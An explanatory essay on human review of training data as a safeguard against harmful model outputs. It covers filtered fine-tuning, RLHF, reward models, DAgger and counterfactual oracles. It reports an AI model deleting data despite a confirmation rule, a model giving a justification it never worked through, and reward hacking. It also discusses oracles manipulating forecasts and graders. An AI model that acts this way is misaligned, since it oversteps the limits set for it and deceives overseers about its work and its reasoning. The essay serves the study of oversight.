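# Human Review of Supervised Training as a Safeguard Against Harmful Machine Recommendations

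## What does it mean to review a machine's recommendation before it is reinforced?

Human review of training is a safety measure for machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples and feedback instead of following rules written by a programmer. A person looks at what the system produces and decides whether anyone should act on it and whether the system should learn from it. In this field, a *recommendation* is an output that proposes an answer or action and has no effect until a person or another system acts on it. A training update *reinforces* an output when it makes outputs like it more likely in future, whatever the training method.

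In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a language model to draft treatment plans, most of which are fine. One plan, for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, prescribes 15 mg of methotrexate once a day. Patients with arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking that dose daily can kill them.

### Two places to stop a bad draft

In the action check, a doctor on the ward reads the model's draft before it goes to the pharmacy and decides whether the hospital will carry it out. Some weeks later, the company that supplies the model gathers several thousand of the hospital's drafts to train the next version. In the training check, somebody decides which of those drafts to use.

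Either check can fail while the other works. Suppose the doctor spots the dose and fixes it in the pharmacy's own software, which the supplier never sees. The original draft stays in the log, unmarked, and the supplier trains on it. The patient is safe, but the next version of the model is a little more likely to write "once a day". Or suppose the doctor, at the end of a night shift, signs the draft without reading it closely. A pharmacist who screens the training set for the supplier later notices the dose and removes the draft, so the model isn't trained on it, but the patient has already taken the wrong dose for a week.

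A little arithmetic shows why it matters whether the checks are separate. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer approves. If the doctor misses one bad draft in ten, the pharmacist does too, and their lapses are unrelated, then one bad draft in a hundred gets past both. A cheaper design lets the doctor's signature settle both questions. Then one in ten gets past both, and each draft that harms a patient also becomes a training example. (Unrelated lapses are a generous assumption anyway. A dose that looks plausible to one tired reader probably looks plausible to the next.)

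In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for review after the event or at the policy level. The doctor's check is control. The pharmacist's check is harder to classify because it comes too late for the patient who took the drug, but before the next version is used to treat others. Manheim and Homewood accept this kind of ambiguity. An inspector at the end of a factory line can count as a separate overseer or as part of a larger controlled system, depending on where management draws the boundary. They ask management to state the method and show how it meets its purpose.

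Each check also needs a default for when the reviewer does nothing. With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until a person agrees, so an unsigned plan stays a draft. With a human *on the loop*, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it, so the order reaches the pharmacy after ten minutes even if the doctor hasn't looked at it. These terms are common in arguments about autonomous weapons, but they also apply to training, where a supplier can admit only the drafts reviewers approve or every draft they don't reject. A distracted doctor would delay a treatment when in the loop but let the daily dose through when on the loop.

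Putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee much by itself. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person must approve a decision the computer has in effect already made, and the design leaves no room for that person's judgement. A check on actions is also weaker when it relies on the model to ask for confirmation than when the software withholds permission until the user confirms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a test session in which a reminder told the model that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. In its private reasoning, the model quoted the reminder but concluded that an earlier instruction to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and it deleted all 120 jobs.

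### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into probabilities for possible outputs. Training nudges those numbers.

In supervised learning, the developer gives the model example inputs, each paired with a label, the output to reproduce. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model assigns to output y on input x, and let y* be the label. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises log π(y* | x) fastest, so the label becomes more probable. The procedure does not check whether the label is good, so a label of "once a day" becomes more probable even if it is bad advice.

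Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main round of training, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The hospital's supplier is doing this. If it uses the model's own earlier drafts as labels, leaving out those that reviewers refused, it is doing *filtered fine-tuning*, the kind of training that the safeguard fits most directly.

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, gives the standard form of the training step. The step follows the gradient of log π(a | q), where a is an output the model produced for a query q, multiplied by an "advantage". The advantage is how much better that output scored than a baseline, such as the average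 of several attempts at the same query. The formula is the same as in supervised training, except that the model supplies the text and the score sets the size and direction of the update.

For a mathematics problem, a program can score an answer by comparing it with the known one. No such program exists for treatment plans in general, so developers train a *reward model*, a second model that takes an output and returns a score predicting how people would judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge a sample of outputs, and the developer fits a reward model to their judgements, then trains the main model to score well on the reward model.

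DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes an early example of this kind of review, a joint project with OpenAI in which a program learned Atari games and simulated robot movements. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Those choices trained a reward predictor, which in turn trained the program. The person had to review only about 0.1% of the behaviour, and in some cases half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough.

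This saves a lot of human effort, but it means nobody vetted the individual updates. The human judgements were used to train the predictor, and the predictor alone scored the other 99.9%. When the researchers stopped the feedback early, the predictor had to estimate rewards for situations no one had rated, and it could overestimate them. In one game, the program began hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend.

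### Four ways to answer a draft

What the doctor's judgement is worth as training data depends on what the software lets the doctor do with it.

The doctor can write the right plan from scratch. This gives the supplier a complete label, but it takes the most time, and the label's quality is limited by the doctor's skill.

Correcting the draft is quicker, because the reviewer only has to change "day" to "week". If the software keeps both versions, the supplier gets a good label and a record of the mistake. Commercial training work often takes this form. Mercor, an American company, supplies physicians and other experts to AI developers. These experts write cases hard enough to make a model answer wrongly and then correct the answer, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work.

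The software can also show the doctor two drafts and record which one the doctor thinks is better. Comparing drafts is easier than writing one, and RLHF has relied on it heavily, but a comparison doesn't show whether either draft is good. Suppose both drafts prescribe methotrexate daily and one adds folic acid, which eases the drug's side effects. The doctor reasonably picks that one, and the software records a dangerous plan as the better draft. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes a similar case with less at stake. A reward model that had learned from people's comparisons of how web pages looked scored the better-looking of two pages higher, although that page's buttons were broken.

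Last, the doctor may only be able to accept or reject. That takes seconds and gives an absolute verdict, which a comparison doesn't. It carries almost no other information. A reviewer who can only refuse can take things out of the training set and cannot put anything in, so if the model never drafts the best treatment, no number of rejections will supply it. Still, the safeguard asks for nothing more than acceptance and rejection, and I suspect

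 that this is much of its appeal.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the safeguard has four premises.

1. The output is visible: a person sees the recommendation before it takes effect and before the model learns from it.
2. The reviewer can recognise harm, and refuses the output when harm is there.
3. A rejection prevents both the act and the learning.
4. The model then behaves the same way on cases that nobody reviews.

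If all four premises hold, the methotrexate draft does not reach the patient or influence the next version of the model, and the hospital can trust the drafts that no one had time to read. However, some of the premises are less certain than others.

A reviewer can easily see everything in a one-page plan, but the plan may misrepresent how the model arrived at it. When Anthropic examined transcripts from the training of Opus 5, it found one in which the model, in its private reasoning, guessed "B" on a folded-cube puzzle because the problem looked familiar. The model's answer then gave a geometrical justification that it had never worked through, so a reviewer who saw only the answer would have seen what looked like an argument rather than a guess.

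*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was safe. The most common answer of three raters was right on 62.5% of items, and one of the models was right on 65.3%. The study deliberately used tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures probably make everyday review look harder than it is. The result for detailed unsafe plans is more relevant to the safeguard. Unaided raters judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, missing about one in ten, while raters assisted by a model judged between 81% and 85% correctly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, may partly explain the difference, though the comparison was observational and the raters were online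 workers, not specialists.

The premise about rejection depends partly on whether the rejection reaches the people who assemble the training set, as the hospital's log showed. It also depends on how the rejection affects the model, since leaving out a bad example differs from teaching the model to avoid it.

The premise about unreviewed cases matters most because there are so many of them. When people review one case in a thousand, the other 999 depend on that premise. One proposal for strengthening it, counterfactual oversight, selects a small random sample for review after the model has decided, and the model always acts as if any decision might be reviewed.

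### Who does the reviewing in 2026

Yang and colleagues arrange the sources of supervision on a ladder according to who does the work, without claiming that higher rungs are better or safer. On the lowest rung, a person supplies an answer, a preference or a judgement for every training example. On the second, developers encode human criteria in something reusable, such as a reward model, a written rubric or a language model that acts as judge. Above that, the reward comes mainly from other evidence, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the model's repeated answers agree. On the top two rungs, the training process also generates its own tasks, and people only set goals and limits and arrange independent audits. RLHF spans the lowest two rungs.

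Many people still take part in this review. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays reporting by the news site 404 Media. The contractors score ChatGPT's replies, including for sycophancy, and the rules forbid them to use AI for this work.

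Reviewers may not all read carefully. A contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media of choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A freelancer in bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. These few anonymous accounts don't show how common these practices are, but they do show that a label given by a person may not reflect that person's judgement.

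Automatic graders now do much of the scoring that directly drives updates. Programs check mathematics and code. For work that is harder to check, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the graders in OpenAI's reinforcement learning as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. Such graders still reflect human judgement indirectly, and it matters whose judgement it was. Sodhi and colleagues searched for written rubrics that would reproduce the preferences of two reward models. The rubric for the model trained on ordinary users' choices favoured concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The rubric for the model trained on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions. A hospital that fitted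 one reward model to its patients' preferences and another to its pharmacists' might expect a similar gap.

Some human review now happens after the model has already learned from the training episodes. For Opus 5, Anthropic used tools built on an earlier Claude model to summarise roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full (some 0.03% of the total), and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly. Anthropic presents this as a way to learn what to watch for in the model's behaviour, not as a test that an episode must pass before it can change the model.

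## How does a rejection change what the model learns?

In filtered fine-tuning, a rejected draft has no direct effect on the model, because the supplier leaves it out of the training data. If rejecting the daily dose of methotrexate makes the next version safer, it does so because the approved drafts include that dose less often than the model's earlier output did.

One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes drafts for a set of cases, often several per case.
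2. Reviewers approve or reject each draft.
3. The supplier deletes the rejected drafts and fine-tunes the model on the rest.
4. The new model writes the next batch, and the process repeats.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a loop of this kind with a program in place of the reviewer. A language model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the program kept the attempts whose answer matched the known one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on those attempts and repeated the process until performance levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model, to avoid overfitting, but used attempts generated by the latest model.

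### What one round does to the odds of harm

Let A(y) be the chance that reviewers approve a draft y. Suppose the new model matches the approved set exactly, so that it writes each draft as often as that draft turns up among the approved ones. Then, for a case x,

new p(y | x) = old p(y | x) × A(y) / Ā

where Ā is the average approval rate for the old model's drafts on that case. Drafts that do better than average with the reviewers become more common, and the rest become rarer.

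Now sort the drafts into harmful and acceptable. A share h is harmful. Reviewers approve harmful drafts with probability m, the miss rate, and acceptable ones with probability a. The harmful drafts that get through make up h × m of the total, and the acceptable ones (1 − h) × a. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful drafts for each acceptable one:

new odds = old odds × (m / a)

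Each round multiplies the odds by m/a again, so after n rounds the factor is (m/a)ⁿ.

The miss rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the filter helps. If a severe reviewer rejects 80% of both harmful and good drafts, then m = a = 0.20, and the next model is as dangerous as the last. A lenient reviewer who approves every good draft and half of the harmful ones halves the odds of a harmful draft each round.

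Here are three cases, each starting with 10% of drafts harmful. The figures are the percentage of drafts that are harmful after each round.

| Case | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most harm (m = 0.20, a = 0.95) | 10 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| Harm looks better than good work (m = 0.97, a = 0.90) | 10 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 19.0 |
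| 8% obvious harm (m = 0.05), 2% subtle harm (m = 0.97), a = 0.90 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The reviewers in the top row miss one harmful draft in five, slightly more than the model-assisted raters whom Shi and colleagues observed judging detailed unsafe plans. Because the errors don't carry over from round to round, three rounds of this mediocre review remove about 99% of the harm. This is the best argument for the safeguard, and a strong one.

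In the middle row, reviewers approve harmful drafts slightly more often than good ones. Competent, well-meaning reviewers can do this. For example, a careful treatment plan might include awkward warnings about liver tests and alcohol that a careless plan leaves out. The careless plan is shorter and reads more confidently, so a hurried doctor may reject it less often. The gap in approval rates is only seven percentage points, but the share of harmful drafts nearly doubles in ten rounds and passes one half in the thirtieth.

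The bottom row is probably closest to practice, since few tasks have only one kind of harm. The obvious harm almost disappears after two rounds, while the subtle kind grows throughout, from 2% to 4.5%. After the tenth round, nearly all the harmful drafts pass review, and almost 99% of the drafts that reviewers reject are good ones. To the supplier this still looks like success, because the share of drafts rejected has fallen from about 17% to just under 10%.

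### What the arithmetic leaves out

No real model fits the approved set exactly. A batch of a few thousand drafts may contain only a few examples of a rare harm, so chance can make that harm more or less common in the next version. Models also generalise, so removing the daily methotrexate drafts might reduce other confusions between daily and weekly drugs, a larger improvement than the formula predicts. But a trait that doesn't show in any single draft can pass through the filter, and the formula doesn't account for it.

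The formula also keeps m and a fixed. Reviewers who have seen one dangerous draft in a thousand may well stop looking for the next, and the harmful drafts that survive several rounds are likely to be the hardest to spot. The cases stay the same from round to round too, whereas a real hospital gets new drugs and new kinds of patients.

Finally, the filter changes what the model learns only if A(y) varies across the drafts the model produces. A treatment that the model never drafts stays at probability zero.

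### Approval as a reward of one

Filtered fine-tuning has the same expected effect as reinforcement learning with a very simple reward, although it looks like supervised learning because the training step uses labels and no scores.

The link shows when the two gradients stand side by side, as in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a reward r(x, y) multiplies the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) of each draft the model writes. Let r be 1 if the reviewer approves a draft and 0 if the reviewer rejects it. Every rejected draft then contributes zero, and what remains is

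expected gradient = Ā × (average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the approved drafts)

The part in brackets is the direction of supervised training on the approved drafts. Multiplying by the approval rate Ā changes the size of the step for that case. If the supplier samples every case equally often and pools all the approved drafts, cases with more approvals supply more training examples, so the weighting across cases matches as well. If the supplier kept just one approved draft per case, the weighting would no longer match.

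Zelikman and colleagues derived the same result for their loop, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer. They called the loop an approximation because they took the model's most probable text instead of a random sample and made many training steps on the same batch. The equality holds strictly only for the first step, while the model in training is still the one that wrote the drafts.

A rejected draft that scores 0 is still discouraged in expectation, because the probabilities of all possible drafts add up to one, so raising those of approved drafts lowers others. Changing the score for rejection from 0 to −1 doubles the length of the expected gradient but keeps its direction. A +1/−1 score is twice the 1/0 score with 1 subtracted, and subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the expected gradient, since the mean of ∇ log π over the model's own outputs is zero. *Think,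 Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) starts from +1 and −1 and also arrives at filtered fine-tuning as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

But developers train on finite batches, not expectations, and in a finite batch, filtering out rejected plans can have a different effect from scoring them −1. Suppose the model writes eight plans for one difficult patient and the reviewer rejects all eight. Under filtering, that patient disappears from the training set, so the model learns nothing about the patients it always gets wrong. With a score of −1, the update makes all eight plans less likely but doesn't indicate which plan should become more likely instead. If the developer measures each score against the average of the eight, as in the training step that Yang and colleagues describe, the scores cancel and there is again no update.

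Penalizing rejected drafts can damage the model when the developer reuses a batch. A probability can't exceed 1, so there is a limit to how much training can gain by making an approved draft more likely. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing a rejected draft down long after its probability has become negligible, damaging the rest of the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes "catastrophic failure" from negative examples and treats removing them as the simple remedy, because the objective then has an upper bound and training is stable. However, according to *Agent Q* (2024), methods that filter out negative examples tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, particularly on reasoning tasks.

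Filtering also doesn't record how bad a rejected draft is. A developer using reinforcement learning can score a clumsy draft at −1 and one that recommends a lethal dose at −100, which changes the direction of the expected gradient. Filtering removes both drafts from the training data, and if reviewers miss them equally often, training suppresses them equally.

A developer can use both treatments in one pipeline. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write several replies to each unsafe request, including an ideal refusal, some flawed refusals (such as one that lectures the user) and one reply that complied. They used only the ideal replies as supervised training data. They then used the whole ranked set to fit a reward that favoured good traits over bad ones, so replies like the flawed refusals got lower scores in the reinforcement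 learning that followed.

### Supplying the right answer

Zelikman and colleagues found that their training loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new problems, because it learned nothing from the ones it failed. They then showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had produced it without help. The starting model added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, the full method reached 89.5% accuracy on adding whole numbers, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

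The filter checked only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer went into the training set. *RL-STaR* (2024) analyses this in a toy problem with two reasoning steps and two possible states at each. In that problem, incorrect reasoning becomes rarer over the rounds, provided that the starting model is better than a random one. This is the favourable case in the odds formula, where m is below a, because faulty reasoning reaches the right answer less often than sound reasoning does.

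An older method from robotics goes further by having the expert correct the learner in every situation it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then performs the task, making its own mistakes, while the expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the old data, retrains the learner on the combined set and repeats the process.

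All this labelling is needed because a learner's mistakes lead to situations the expert never encountered. Suppose a model adjusts a patient's dose every week for a year, and errs 1% of the time in the situations that arise under an expert's care. After one wrong dose, the patient may be in a state that appears nowhere in the training data, where the model errs far more often. For a task of T steps and an error rate of ε in the expert's situations, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, which is about 27 here. If the model instead errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If each departure from the expert counts as one mistake, and loss is the number of mistakes, u is at most 1 and the bound is about half a mistake over the year.

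Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. More recordings of a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off by the end of 15 rounds of about a thousand labelled images each. In a Mario game, the learner trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away and never showed how to get unstuck.

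As in DAgger, a human who reviews drafts sees the situations the model creates, but rejecting a draft doesn't show the model the right action. If a reviewer could only delete laps with a fall in them, the kart would train on the clean laps and probably still not learn to recover. This matters less for a single one-page plan, because T is one, but it matters a good deal for a system that acts over many steps. DAgger also requires more expertise than rejection does, because the expert has to know the right action and not just recognise a wrong one.

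### Where repeated selection ends

What happens if a supplier keeps going for many rounds? Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the theory for a slightly different kind of review. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up in datasets on which others train new models. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r measures how much users like it. When K is large, the next model is

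new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

Replacing e^r with the approval probability A turns this into the reviewer's update from above, so the main results also apply to accepting and rejecting.

They proved that the average of e^r rises every round by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by its maximum. The improvement is driven by variation in quality among the outputs, which shrinks as the model improves. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model did. They also found an exact link to RLHF, which in its standard form maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. With large K, t rounds of selection give the same model as RLHF with β = 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to weakening that penalty.

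The proofs assume that the model can fit any distribution exactly, that the reward is bounded and never changes, and that the starting model gives some probability to outputs with close to the maximum reward. These assumptions are generous, but a more serious problem is that the procedure maximises approval. In the mixed case in the table, subtle harm has the highest approval rate of the three kinds of draft, so in the theorem's limit the model would produce only subtle harm. Subtle harm would make up more than half of all drafts by round 51.

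*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies accept-or-reject review directly, so it is the closest theory to the safeguard. Its model is a straight-line fit to data, and its reviewer accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what the reviewer believes. Filtering can help in the short term because it removes noise from the model's output, but in the long term the fit converges to the centre of the reviewer's beliefs. Stricter review changes how fast the fit gets there but not where it ends up. Unless the reviewer is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The proof covers only linear regression, but the researchers saw the same pattern in experiments with a generator of handwritten digits. After training on 500 real images and then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds, the generator drew clear digits, while a copy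 trained on unfiltered output degenerated.

Mixing in data from outside the loop is the usual way to limit this drift. Ferbach and colleagues tested it on small pictures of ten kinds of object, with an image classifier choosing the pictures it was most confident about. The rule favoured no kind of object, yet when the model trained only on selected pictures, some kinds crowded out others within ten rounds. When two thirds of each round's training data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the theory to raters who differ and make random errors. They showed that pure self-training converges, but a small change in the reward can greatly change where it ends up. Outside data prevents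 this, though their guarantee for a user choosing among K outputs requires it to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, which is over half for two outputs and over three quarters for four.

For the hospital, the requirement can be much lower. Suppose a share α of each round's training set consists of plans that are free of harm. In the middle row of the table, where harmful drafts look better than good ones, the harmful share shrinks whenever α is above 1 − a/m, which is a little over 7%. If experts wrote one plan in ten, the harmful share would slowly fall instead of growing. These plans must be free of the subtle harm, so whoever writes them has to know something that the reviewers don't.

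In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied what happens when a fraction of raters choose by a different reward. If that reward correlates positively with the genuine one, the model still improves. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data is not by itself enough to restore the guarantee. On this account, a contractor who picks outputs at random only slows training, but one who deliberately picks the worst outputs can make the model worse.

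Reviewers can also disagree in good faith. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models an owner who selects outputs first and a public that selects among what remains. Under the same kind of assumptions (fixed rewards, exact fitting), only outputs that both sides rate highest survive. If there are none, the public's preferences determine which of the owner's favourites survive. This first-mover advantage seems to depend on the details of the set-up. With plain approval and rejection, the approval probabilities of two successive filters multiply, so their order makes no difference.

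A model can, however, end up serving more than one group's taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use one group's reward for each selection with probability q and another's with probability 1 − q. If the two groups' favourite outputs don't overlap, each group cares little for the other's, and the starting model produces some of both, then the final model keeps both kinds in proportions close to q and 1 − q. This works because every selection yields exactly one training example, so each group has a fixed share of the examples. If a supplier instead pools whatever two groups of doctors approve, neither group's share is fixed, and the kind of draft with the highest overall approval rate still takes over. A supplier that wanted to keep both groups' treatments would have to fix how many approved drafts it takes from each.

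## Is supervised training easier to oversee than reinforcement learning?

Supervised training is easier to oversee than reinforcement learning when the person writing the label hasn't seen the model's output. A doctor who writes a treatment plan from the patient's notes alone gives the supplier a label that the model's draft could not have influenced. In filtered fine-tuning, the label is a model's draft that a reviewer has read and approved, and the expected effect is the same as reinforcement learning with a reward of one for approval. Both methods count as supervised training, but most of the argument for its safety applies only when the label is written without seeing the draft.

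### Forecasts that nobody reads

The argument is clearest for an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, gives these conditions for training one safely:

- **Supervised training.** A program measures the distance between the oracle's answer and a label, and training reduces that distance.
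- **Independent labels.** The answer stays sealed until the label exists. People may read the question in the meantime, but not the answer.
- **Online learning.** The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, so it can adjust as the world changes.
- **Random selection.** After the oracle has answered, chance decides whether the answer stays sealed for training or goes to the people who asked.

Random selection also provides a statistical guarantee, which Dai takes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Sealing the answers stops a prediction from causing the outcome it predicts. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* gives the example of an oracle that predicts a company's shares will fall sharply by the end of the day. The shares then fall because everyone believes the oracle.

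Suppose an oracle forecasts the closing price of a share each morning, and its loss is the square of its error. Left alone, the share closes at 95 or 105 with equal chance. If the public reads a forecast below 50, shareholders panic and sell until the price matches it, while higher forecasts have no effect. The average loss is then:

| Forecast | Published in the morning | Sealed until the close |
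|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 0 | 3,625 |

When the forecast is published, one that causes a panic scores better than the best honest one. Reinforcement learning tries out different forecasts, so it would tend towards the one that causes a panic. Supervised training treats the closing price as fixed when it computes the gradient, so a model that starts by forecasting 90 moves towards 100 and never reaches the forecast that causes the panic. But a model that starts at 40 has no error to correct, so it stays there. Sealing the forecast fixes this, because the share then closes near 100 and the large error moves the model away from 40.

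When the public reads the forecast, the oracle isn't trained on that day's result. The forecast therefore predicts what the price would be if nobody read it, and it may turn out wrong once people act on it.

The scheme can also fail when there are several oracles. If one bank seals its forecast on a day when other banks publish theirs, the closing price it trains on already reflects the other forecasts. According to another comment in the same discussion, the oracles would then learn from one another and could still make manipulative predictions, unless their owners coordinated the random choice.

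### When the labeller has read the draft

The hospital could meet Dai's conditions. For a random sample of patients, the software would hide the model's draft while a doctor wrote a plan, and the supplier would train on the doctor's plan. For these patients, the doctor would spend as much time as without a model.

Ordinary review breaks the condition that labels be independent of the model's output, because the reviewer has to read the draft to judge it. In a reply to a critic, Dai puts supervised learning in the same risk category as reinforcement learning when the labels are made after someone has looked at the output. In both, an output can do well through its effect on the person judging it, even if the model has no intention of producing that effect, as with the careless treatment plan that reads more confidently than a careful one.

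Corrected drafts fall somewhere in between. Suppose a doctor working alone would prescribe a patient 10 mg of methotrexate a week. The draft says 15 mg a week, which is within the usual range, so the doctor leaves it. The label is now 15 mg, the same as the draft, so the model has nothing to correct. The label shows only that the doctor didn't object, although in the supplier's records it looks like an expert's own prescription.

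### Turner's objection and Dai's change of mind

Sealing the answer keeps it away from the labeller, but a computer still has to compare it with the label to calculate the loss. Alex Turner, commenting on Dai's post, objected that this computer is a physical system that the oracle's output can affect. He said the program making the comparison might have a flaw that a particular string of characters could trigger. He thought that making the grader hard to hack had the same problems as confining a dangerous system in a box. Dai asked whether the risk would at least be much smaller if the answer stayed in memory until a simple comparison with an independent label. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its loss, wouldn't optimise for hacking the grader.

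Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why supervised learning does little to reinforce a related kind of manipulation, in which one answer makes a later question easier. Suppose a slightly worse answer on Monday would make Tuesday's question much easier. Monday's gradient pushes the network away from the worse answer. Tuesday's gradient strengthens the parts of the network that produced Tuesday's good answer, which need not be the parts that made Monday's answer worse. Reinforcement learning explicitly credits earlier actions with later rewards, so it can learn the trade-off. Demski allows that under supervised learning the same part of a network might by chance produce both answers, but he thinks this would be fragile.

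This argument is about what the gradient favours, so it is weaker if training happens to produce a model that itself plans towards a goal, called a mesa-optimizer. Dai compared two such models. One aims for a small distance between its answer and the label, and the other aims for a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. As long as no hacking occurs in training, they give the same answers, so reviewing those answers cannot distinguish them. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting a model to have the goal that training was meant to produce.

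Dai then noticed that even the first model might be unsafe, because it could reduce the distance by changing the label. The designer would need what Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent", a model that behaves as if it had no influence on the label even when it does.

He later added a note to the post saying he no longer believed that reward hacking can't happen under these conditions. He took a more cautious view in a comment on *Partial Agency*. He still thought gradient descent wouldn't produce a model that manipulates future questions, but he thought it might produce one that manipulates the current loss or label. Such a model could answer a very wide range of questions well until it understood its computer well enough to take control of it by outputting a particular string.

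One commenter found this surprising, since a goal defined by a memory location requires a complicated model of the computer. The commenter compared this to animals, which avoid pain, a simple thing to detect, and don't explicitly pursue the spread of their DNA. Dai answered that a model with a simpler goal would do less well on diverse training data, so enough further training might still replace it. Another commenter suggested that a good goal could turn into a bad one because some labels are wrong, so "whatever is stored as the label" matches the training signal slightly better than "the correct answer" does.

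Nobody in this exchange had experimental evidence. If a model can't exploit its grader, independent labels remove its incentive to influence people, which is an advantage over training on approval. For a far more capable model, the scheme's safety also depends on what goal, if any, the model has learned.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Other proposals accept that a person will judge what the system does, and try to limit what the system can gain from influencing that person. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes an agent that estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the agent relies on predicted ratings, the overseer rarely has to rate anything, and one person could oversee many agents.

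The overseer rates actions because judging outcomes directly would require someone who could, at least in principle, evaluate the entire future. A capable agent given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who would correct it. An approval-directed agent would hide the error only if it expected the overseer to approve of hiding it. For example, Christiano argues that an apathetic overseer who evaluates actions superficially would produce a lackadaisical agent, and would soon notice. He also hoped to avoid locking in early design mistakes, since an approval-directed agent would help correct its own design if the overseer wanted that.

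How the overseer rates actions still matters. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge 0.01, so the agent drives. The overseer could fix this by giving a high rating only to actions that were sensible given what the agent knew, or by making the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, if unnecessary caution gets 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing bridge gets 0, caution has the higher expected rating, at 0.995 compared with 0.99 for driving. A doctor who approves only the best plan for each patient creates the same problem, but can avoid it by approving any safe plan, because the cautious plan is then certain of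 approval.

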